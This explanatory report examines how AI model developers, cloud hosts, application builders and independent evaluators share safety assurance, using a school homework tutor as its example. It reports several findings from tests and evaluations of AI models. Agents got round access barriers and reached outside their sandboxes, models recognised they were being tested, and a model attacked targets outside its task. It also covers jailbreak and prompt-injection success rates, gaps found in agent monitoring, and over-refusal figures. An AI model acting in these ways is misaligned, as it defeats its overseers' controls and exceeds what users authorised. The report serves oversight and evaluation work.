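# Who Assures the Safety of an AI Product: Model Developers, Independent Evaluators and Application Builders

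## Who supplies what in an AI product, and what is layered assurance?

Several organisations are usually involved in a single AI product. A model developer trains a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, and offers it to other companies. A builder rents access to the model and uses it to make a narrower application, such as a tutoring bot or a tool that writes software. A cloud host often runs the model on its own machines and handles the builder's requests. A deployer, such as a school or an employer, provides the finished application to users. Independent evaluators are outside bodies that test a model, a product or a company's safety practices.

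Assurance is evidence that gives other people justified confidence in a safety claim. If a builder tells schools that its tutor is safe for twelve-year-olds, test results that the schools can inspect begin to provide assurance. Layered assurance means resting that confidence on several parties, each adding protections or checks at the point in the chain that it controls. Whether this works depends a good deal on what each party can see and change.

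### The parties and their powers

Suppose a small company sells schools a homework tutor that uses one of Anthropic's Claude models. The company accesses the model through Bedrock, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs models from several developers. When a pupil types a question about photosynthesis, the application adds the company's standing instructions, sends everything to Bedrock and shows the pupil the reply.

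| Party | In the example | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | Training data, the model's internals, its own test results | The model, its built-in safeguards, the rules on permitted uses |
| Cloud host | AWS | Messages, as far as its retention rules allow | Infrastructure security, abuse detection, the choice of models on offer |
| Builder | The tutor company | Everything its application sends and receives | Choice of model, instructions, its own filters, what it logs |
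| Deployer | The school | How pupils use the tutor in class, plus any logs the builder offers | Who gets access, for which lessons, under what supervision |
| User | The pupil | The replies | The questions, and whether to report a bad reply |
| Independent evaluator | A testing body or auditor | Whatever one of the other parties opens to it | Nothing directly |

A builder can also access a model directly from its developer through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that only the developer then controls the model's data and design, so only the developer can repair the model. The developer can also restrict and monitor what customers do.

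Developers lose much of that monitoring when a cloud company hosts their models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees no logs, prompts or outputs. However, AWS has reserved the right to share metrics from its abuse classifiers with developers. Microsoft similarly promises that OpenAI does not get customers' messages to the OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, though authorised Microsoft employees may read some messages that suggest abuse.

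The terms differ between models and change over time. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that builders who wanted that model had to let AWS send prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days' retention and human review, whereas data for every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. AWS has since dropped the sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a builder must still opt in before using Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, and AWS keeps the messages for up to 30 days, but any human review happens inside AWS and Anthropic receives nothing. Anthropic still requires the review as a condition of access. For most OpenAI models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it keeps nothing. The tutor company's choice of model therefore also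 determines whether someone at AWS may read a child's homework questions, and a school will not know this unless it asks which model it is paying for.

The builder has the most control over what the pupil sees, but works within limits set by others. AWS advises builders to confirm, before any engineering starts, that the developer's acceptable-use policy permits their intended use, because the restrictions vary between models. The developer's protections also apply in the finished application. Claude Fable 5.1 comes with classifiers that block some requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences, and according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, refusals are materially more frequent than with earlier Claude models. When a request is blocked, the builder's program receives an ordinary response with a refusal marker and the category of the restriction. A question about how viruses infect cells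 might conceivably trigger such a classifier. The tutor company would then have to decide whether the pupil sees a blank screen, an apology or a suggestion to ask the teacher.

### Runtime safeguards and assurance activities

Built-in safeguards are the protections the model developer supplies: its own classifiers, account monitoring, and refusal training, which makes the model decline certain requests. A content filter is a classifier or rule outside the main model that blocks or flags its inputs or outputs. Any party in the chain can run one. The blocking classifiers in Claude Fable 5.1 are built-in content filters, and AWS encourages builders to add their own checks on what users type.

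A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, used to judge a risk. A tester might put several hundred questions about self-harm to the homework tutor and count the unsafe replies. In red-teaming, testers play hostile or mischievous users and look for wording that gets past the protections. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, includes a comment in which the research group ARC argues that testing a system only under its intended conditions of use is not enough. ARC says thorough testing for dangerous capabilities must let the red team fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

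An audit is broader than a test. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an entity's actions or properties, evaluating that evidence, and communicating the result to the people concerned. The entity can be a company, a procedure or a piece of software. An auditor might use evaluation results as evidence and also ask who at the company read them before the release.

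Built-in safeguards and content filters are runtime safeguards, which act while the product runs and can stop a particular message or action. Evaluations, red-teaming and audits are assurance activities, which make a product safer only when somebody acts on the findings. Microsoft's terms describe both kinds. Its filters check each prompt and reply as the service processes them, while its safety evaluation of a model that a customer has fine-tuned ends in a single logged verdict, deployable or not deployable. Mökander and colleagues point out that an auditor's report may recommend actions, but the company under audit remains responsible for taking them.

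The two kinds also fail differently. If a filter misses a harmful reply, one pupil reads it. If an auditor overlooks a weakness in the filter, no one is affected immediately, but every later message goes through the same weak filter. A sales brochure that counts three filters and two audits as five layers of safety is therefore adding unlike things, since a pupil's message passes through only the three filters.

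Some arrangements are hard to classify. Microsoft's abuse monitoring looks for recurring patterns across a customer's traffic and may lead Microsoft to slow or suspend the account, so it does much more about repeated abuse than about a first bad message. It counts here as a runtime safeguard because it can end in a block. Mökander and colleagues list, among the methods for auditing applications, automated programs that watch a system's outputs and intervene when they leave a set range. Under the distinction used here, such a program is a runtime safeguard, and checking that it exists and works is the audit.

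### Governance, model and application audits

Mökander and colleagues wrote the fullest early plan for combining the assurance activities, while the EU AI Act was still a draft. They argued that older AI audits, which check a hiring tool or a medical scanner against the rules of its sector, don't work when one company trains a model and hundreds of others adapt it. They proposed auditing at three levels, with outside auditors at each.

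A governance audit examines the model developer as an organisation, which in the example is Anthropic. The auditor reviews whether the company's management and quality systems can catch risks specific to language models, compiles a dated record of how the company designed, trained and tested the model, and maps who is responsible for what. This needs the deepest access of all, to staff, premises, internal documents and training data. The full report goes to the company's directors and usually stays private, though the auditor can prepare extracts for law enforcers and application builders.

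A model audit examines the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a product. This is difficult because the model has no particular purpose yet. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing characteristics that are relevant to known harms, carry over predictably into applications and can be measured. Their four examples are performance, robustness against unexpected or hostile input, resistance to the extraction of training data, and truthfulness. For truthfulness they point to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions across 38 domains, but caution that a high score does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field, a caveat that matters more than the score for a chemistry tutor. A model auditor needs access to the model and its training data, but not to the company's internal processes.

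An application audit covers the finished product, here the homework tutor. In one part, auditors check whether the tutor's purpose is lawful and ethical and falls within the developer's intended uses for the model. In the other, they examine the tutor's effects on different groups of users, regardless of its intended purpose, before release and continuously afterwards. Application auditors need much less access, often only the ability to send questions and read replies. Mökander and colleagues want governance and model audits to be obligatory for all model developers, application audits to be used selectively, and the results to be published at least in summary.

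The paper argues that auditors should examine models as well as applications, even though harm happens in applications, because some faults can be found or fixed only at one level. How training data was gathered is a matter for the developer. What counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction, so an auditor can say little about it until the model is used in a particular setting. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) makes the same argument when it extends the scheme to systems that produce images, audio and code.

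Most of the scheme's value is supposed to come from the links between levels. The developer states the model's intended and forbidden uses, and the application auditor checks the product against that statement. The model auditor records the model's limitations, and the application auditor checks whether the builder took them into account. If the model auditor found that the model was weak at multi-step arithmetic, the application auditor would ask what the tutor company had done about it. Information also has to travel upwards. Logs of the tutor's use in real classrooms should inform the next version of the model and its published description, and the governance auditor checks that the developer has a way to take in such feedback.

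This return path looks like the weakest part of the plan, given the cloud terms above. Anthropic receives no prompts or outputs from Bedrock, so it gets a log of the tutor's mistakes only if the tutor company chooses to send one. The privacy rule that protects the pupil also removes the developer's most direct evidence of how its model behaves with children. The plan would need a separate channel for such reports and someone willing to fund it.

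The scheme also leaves a gap at the builder's level, because an auditor inspects the developer's organisation but only the builder's product. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for builders as well, but judged them too difficult to carry out because so many scattered companies build on these models. That is understandable, but even under the full scheme nobody would examine how the tutor company trains its staff, handles complaints or decides to loosen a filter.

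The paper acknowledges other limits to its scheme. Auditors lack reliable measures of notions such as truthfulness or robustness, and a benchmark score may not measure what its name suggests. The scheme also leaves open whether private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profit organisations or international organisations should do the auditing, and private firms would depend financially on good relations with the companies they inspect. Some harms, such as the loss of translators' jobs, are political questions that no audit of a technology will settle. The scheme makes most sense while few organisations can train a large model, which cheaper training or openly released models would change. The evidence for it is a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers. The paper reports no trial of the three audits working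 together, so its claim that they reinforce one another rests on reasoning.

### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose the tutor gives a pupil dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products. The fault might lie in the training data, in the builder's instructions, in a filter set too loosely, or in the school's decision to let younger children use a tool meant for older ones. Brown describes this as the problem of many hands, in which a small change by one company in the chain can have large effects in the finished system, and it is hard to say afterwards whose act caused the harm.

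The uncertainty also affects how people behave beforehand. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners that found a "deeply dislocated sense of accountability". The practitioners readily acknowledged harms but nearly always thought that dealing with them was the job of someone outside their own team. When every party can point to another layer, each has a reason to do less, so the extra layers may add less safety than intended. The interviews show that this attitude exists but don't measure how much damage it does.

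Naming a responsible party does not give it the means to act. The EU AI Act assigns duties to "providers" and "deployers", but a small builder may have neither the expertise nor the access to correct an error in the model its product uses. It may also have little power to negotiate better terms. Brown notes that upstream companies are often larger and that their customers may have to accept the contract offered, as many already do with cloud services. A single flaw in a widely used model can also appear in several hundred products at once, while each builder sees only the complaints about its own product.

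## What do model developers test, and what do their tests tell the builder of an application?

A builder cannot inspect the training of the model it rents, so it depends largely on what the developer chooses to publish. Most of that appears in the system card, the developer's report on its safety tests and decisions for a model. Two cards from September 2026 illustrate current practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers a model that the homework tutor might use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the most capable model that OpenAI had broadly released by then.

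### Dangerous capabilities

Developers test whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. They set thresholds in advance, meaning levels of ability that call for stronger protections, and compare each new model with them. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for severe risks, CB-1 capabilities relate to making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 capabilities to making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, largely because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from three weeks earlier, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far the model could replace scarce human experts. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

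OpenAI has a similar scheme, the Preparedness Framework, and Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, Astra can discover weaknesses that nobody knew about in a wide range of heavily defended software and write working attacks on them, and it needs no step-by-step human direction to do so. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra anyway, after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions.

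Critics doubt that such results show as much as the companies claim. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. Anthropic does give a reason in its comparison with Mythos 5.1, but that reason depends on an earlier judgement about another model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that developers rely too much on fixed question sets and red-teaming. They want developers to measure how much more harm a person could do with the model than with conventional tools, which requires tests with real people.

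For the tutor company, the practical result of this testing is the set of classifiers that come with the model. Anthropic designed those classifiers to deal with weapons rather than biology homework.

### Refusals, self-harm and children

To test for everyday harms, a developer counts unacceptable replies to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, called over-refusals. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 rarely over-refused. In single-message tests, it gave harmless replies slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but did worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion).

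Its results on child safety and mental health were "comparable" to those of Opus 5. A company that sells to schools learns little from this unless it looks up the older model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, that model rarely refused reasonable requests. It also gave too much detail in some harm-reduction answers, which are meant to make a risky activity less dangerous, so a fifteen-year-old who asked about drugs could get an overly detailed answer.

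OpenAI built its main test set from conversations that resemble difficult cases in real traffic, choosing ones that its existing models handled badly. The scores therefore show whether a new model has improved, but OpenAI warns that they don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. In the self-harm tests, the model typically has to recognize the danger from the whole conversation because no single message reveals it. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in all of these tests.

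OpenAI also ran tests for users under 18 in six categories: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every category and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI ran these tests with its under-18 protections in place, but it ran its main test set without the safeguards that surround the model in production. A builder therefore can't assume that its own product, with different protections, would match the under-18 results.

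Tests of this kind are fairly new as a standard part of a release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports baseline results on emotional reliance and mental health after an update to ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, which OpenAI credited with reducing undesirable responses by 65–80%.

### Attacks and behaviour at work

OpenAI has partly automated its red-teaming by using other AI models to write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusal training. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training, so a good score is less likely to reflect memorised attacks. In a harder version, the attacking model adapts its approach after each reply, and Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt.

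In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping the model will follow them. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tried a separate collection of 1,810 attacks. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tutor reads worksheets uploaded by strangers, Gray Swan's figure is more useful because it accounts for repeated attempts, which a stranger is free to make.

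Alignment tests check whether a model pursues what its users want and stays within its limits, especially when it works for long stretches on its own. In one OpenAI test, models doing office work met a barrier, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI left out the production controls that might have stopped the models. Anthropic relies on an automated behavioural audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far.

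A model may behave well in such a test because it recognises the test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 36% of the audit transcripts for Opus 5.5, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share rose to 43% for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates, in the Mythos 5.2 card, how much this awareness changes behaviour or in which direction. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The audit score is still evidence, but I would give it less weight than results from tests in which the model has no reason to suspect it is being tested.

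### The release decision

Test results can change the conditions of a release without preventing it. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks, so some harmless security questions will fail while it works to reduce false alarms. Anthropic can also release one model with two levels of safeguards, as its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes. Fable is the version for general use.

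Developers can also use tests to limit a model's use within their own company. OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment tests before its own staff could widely use them as coding agents, and it paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards. It then released Astra to customers, although the model had looked for a way round a barrier in 19% of runs of the office test. An imperfect result on one test therefore doesn't necessarily stop a release.

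A model's developer profits from its release and also judges its test results, and some insiders think developers judge too leniently. David Robinson led the writing of the Astra system card and then resigned from OpenAI. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his statement that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". This is one former employee's view of the culture, and it doesn't show that any particular score is wrong.

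A card can also change after release. OpenAI revised Astra's card three times in September. One revision corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test, so a builder who saved the card on launch day has incorrect health scores.

### What a builder inherits

Refusal training is part of the model, so it reaches every product that uses it. OpenAI says it trained Astra to apply stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. In a homework tutor, the model may have little evidence of a user's age unless the builder's instructions state that the users are children. Other protections for teenagers are part of ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer app: reminders to take a break, limits on some sensitive content, and tools for parents. The tutor company would have to build its own versions.

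Classifiers can behave differently in a developer's own apps and through its API. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when a classifier flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered instead. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the customer had enabled a fallback. A builder who tried the model in Anthropic's app and then used it in a tutoring application could therefore be surprised by blank replies. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8 and lets organisations whose biological research suffers apply for verified access.

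The system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, is the easiest protection to overlook. In its card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes weaknesses on self-harm and child safety that it had addressed largely through the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer app, and not yet in the model. A builder who uses the API writes their own system prompt, so they don't get that fix. OpenAI likewise says it includes a standard prompt against deceptive behaviour in all its own products.

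Monitoring is harder to classify. OpenAI has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever customers use Astra with tools. Anthropic has a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse just after replying. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5 the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because the comparison is with another classifier, these figures don't account for harm that both miss. Anthropic receives no messages from Bedrock, so builders there shouldn't expect it to notice trouble in their products.

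Developers monitor and test their models against their own policies. Zhang and colleagues look for requests that may violate Anthropic's Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude, and Anthropic's standard safety tests cover the same policy. A school has other standards, so if the tutor writes a pupil's whole essay, it may be useless to the teacher without breaking any of Anthropic's rules.

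### Single prompts and refusal rates

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) describes some weaknesses of common tests. Its recommendations are based on the company's own experience, not an experiment, so figures on the size of the problem have to come from other work.

One recommendation is not to treat refusals as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a refusal test while failing to direct anyone to help. "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure," Anthropic writes, in a passage quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A high refusal rate on dangerous prompts also doesn't show whether a model will answer harmless ones. In *RefusalBench*, a set of tests with biology prompts, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts.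 Their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20, which a biology teacher could work with, to 91% for Kimi K2.6, which a teacher would soon give up on.

Anthropic also warns against judging a model by its reply to one message, because people often extract harmful information gradually. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the company's example of a romance scam, which the user presents as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they suggest a plan to target vulnerable people. To catch this, Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

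A builder can't compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's test results without knowing how each company scores them. In its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of replies that comply with its policies. A model that gives nineteen good replies and one dangerous one scores 95% by OpenAI's method and fails by Anthropic's. Anthropic's rule seems better suited to a tutor, since one dangerous reply can harm a child, but it also makes long conversations look worse than short ones.

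Developers often use an AI model to score the replies, and this grader can be wrong too. According to Kumari, Anthropic notes that such graders may favour longer answers or models from their own company. They may also pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. Anthropic therefore wants developers to check AI graders against human experts and to report statistical uncertainty.

### Why a good result may not carry over

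Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for outside researchers, recommends testing a model with an access route and environment that match the risk. By that standard, a system card is only a starting point for a builder, because an application changes almost everything around the model.

The builder's instructions alone can greatly change a model's behavior. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic placed Claude models in deliberately weak sandboxes, closed areas meant to contain an AI agent. Recent models looked or reached outside in 21–32% of the scenarios, but in about 2% or less when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules.

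The effect also depends on the model. OpenAI tested several models on office tasks with and without a policy telling them when to ask for the user's approval. With the policy, the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, fell from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, the flagship, and from 19.7% to 7.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A company building on Luna would therefore be wrong to rely on the flagship's result, because a system prompt that omitted the policy would lead to far more unintended outcomes with Luna than with Astra.

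A model's settings also affect how well it resists attacks. Cisco's multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. Builders may well switch reasoning off to save time and money. They can't do this with Opus 5.5, which removes one way for an application to differ from the model that Anthropic tested.

Tools and retrieved documents give attackers new places to hide instructions, and a tool can turn a bad reply into a bad action. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the published scores describe a different model. The users may differ from those the testers had in mind. A twelve-year-old may describe self-harm in slang or half-sentences, or in a language that the tests barely covered. If the product keeps a memory, a tutoring conversation may last all term, while a test ends after a set number of turns.

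Developers sometimes test something close to a particular product. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal tests on each other's models in 2025, OpenAI's tests included a "tutor jailbreak test". But no developer can reproduce the instructions, documents and users of every company that uses its model.

### What only the developer can test

Developers can fairly reply to these complaints that some capabilities matter in every application and only the developer can test for them properly. For example, to learn how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a variant with reduced safety training, since the ordinary model might have refused and hidden the ability. The variant was more capable at this than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. A tutor company that rents access to a model has no comparable variant to test, and few such companies employ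 anyone who could judge the results. The developer can also find a weakness during training and fix it for every builder, so that they don't each have to work around it.

The argument is convincing for weapons, cyberattacks and resistance to jailbreaks. It doesn't extend to whether a tutor gives safe and useful replies to a particular school's pupils, which depends on choices that the developer never sees. *AI Safety in Practice*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a 2024 workshop whose participants wanted each party to run tests suited to its own role. They also recommended that companies which integrate a model into a product keep retesting as the model changes. For the tutor company, that means keeping a set of realistic pupil conversations and rerunning it before every switch to a new model, even when the new system card reports better scores.

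## What do independent evaluators check, and how independent are they?

Builders and schools have good reason to want a second opinion on a developer's own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside assessments are meant to confirm or add evidence to safety claims and to guard against blind spots. How much anyone can conclude from an assessment depends on what the evaluators examined and how far the company controlled their work.

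### Models, safeguards, companies and applications

Independent evaluators may examine a model on its own, a model with its safeguards, a company's practices, or a finished application. A result for one may reveal little about the others.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task without being asked to. This matters because an attacker may one day find a way past the classifiers, and a builder could reasonably take it as a reason to limit what its assistant can reach. But the result doesn't show how often the released Astra would do the same with its classifiers on, let alone how a coding assistant with no internet access would behave, so it would be wrong to use it as an estimate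 of how often the builder's assistant will misbehave.

Evaluators often remove safeguards on purpose. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Such tests measure the refusal training that an application builder inherits, but not the developer's classifiers.

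Evaluators also test the safeguards themselves. In July and August 2026, two safety non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several new weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has since fixed, but they haven't verified the fixes. The findings concern agents working inside OpenAI, so a builder whose assistant is monitored differently learns only that such systems can have gaps.

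To judge a company's practices, evaluators need to see its internal evidence and ask how it reached its decisions. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data, and could hardly have reached this view just by prompting a model.

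Outside evaluators also examine some finished products, mostly ones that model developers built themselves, unlike the homework tutor. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how, in 2025, American and British government testers examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users, along with some of its safeguards.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole from a part that doesn't represent it. An auditor may examine a company's flagship model and miss a riskier one that only staff use. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm once it has tools and works through a long task. A company may protect its public service well but its model files badly, so a thief could run the model without safeguards. Results can also go out of date when someone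 changes the settings around a model, even if the model stays the same.

Brundage and colleagues wrote about model developers, but that last problem is greater for application builders, who choose most of the settings. Many earlier evaluations left out most of these settings. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that evaluators used to treat models as chatbots and prompt them as a user would.

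### Four levels of assurance

An outside assessment can last three weeks or several years, and readers of the published summary may not realise how much the length matters. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company deserves. Miles Brundage formerly led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

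| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with the option of switching off classifiers; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring failures in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
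| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing power; safety documents; staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
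| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examine is the one customers get, but they still assume that nobody is deceiving them. At AAL-3, they no longer assume this for most matters. AAL-4 is for cases such as a treaty between rival states, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

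A high assurance level doesn't mean that a company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor. Readers would therefore learn almost nothing about safety from a sales brochure that mentioned an "AAL-2 audit" without the auditor's conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice at the end of 2025 as AAL-1. Most outside evaluators then had the same access as ordinary users. Assessments were one-off and concentrated on models rather than on how companies manage risk. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible, though the paper suggests heavy investment might make them so in 2027.

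Cost is also an obstacle. The paper very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. A leading developer could easily afford any of these, but a small tutor company probably couldn't afford even the cheapest.

The scheme is a proposal, and some of its many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand for them. Nobody has yet shown that audits at higher levels find more faults. The levels are still useful for comparing how much time and access companies have given evaluators, and how much the evaluators had to take on trust.

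### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator's staff work inside a model developer and can use its internal systems. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such arrangements in an essay on slowing the pace of AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that outside assessors would get "employee-like access" at his company too.

The idea had precedents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers. The pilot had a one-month assessment window and covered the danger from AI agents that the companies use themselves.

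On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work inside the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

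Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying that some safety information could help malicious people or competitors if made public, so it shows the information to outsiders who can publish reasoned conclusions.

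Anthropic has three tiers of terms for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. The highest tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could therefore keep an embarrassing conclusion from the public, but it says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on terms that are still at an early stage.

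The ban on customer data protects pupils and programmers who use Claude. It also prevents METR's staff from reading conversations from the homework tutor, so the evaluators with the widest access to the developer still see little of what happens in applications.

### METR's first findings from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, is the fullest published example of what deep access can produce. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes the assessment as separate from the embedded programme because the work began earlier. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. It had data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's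 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

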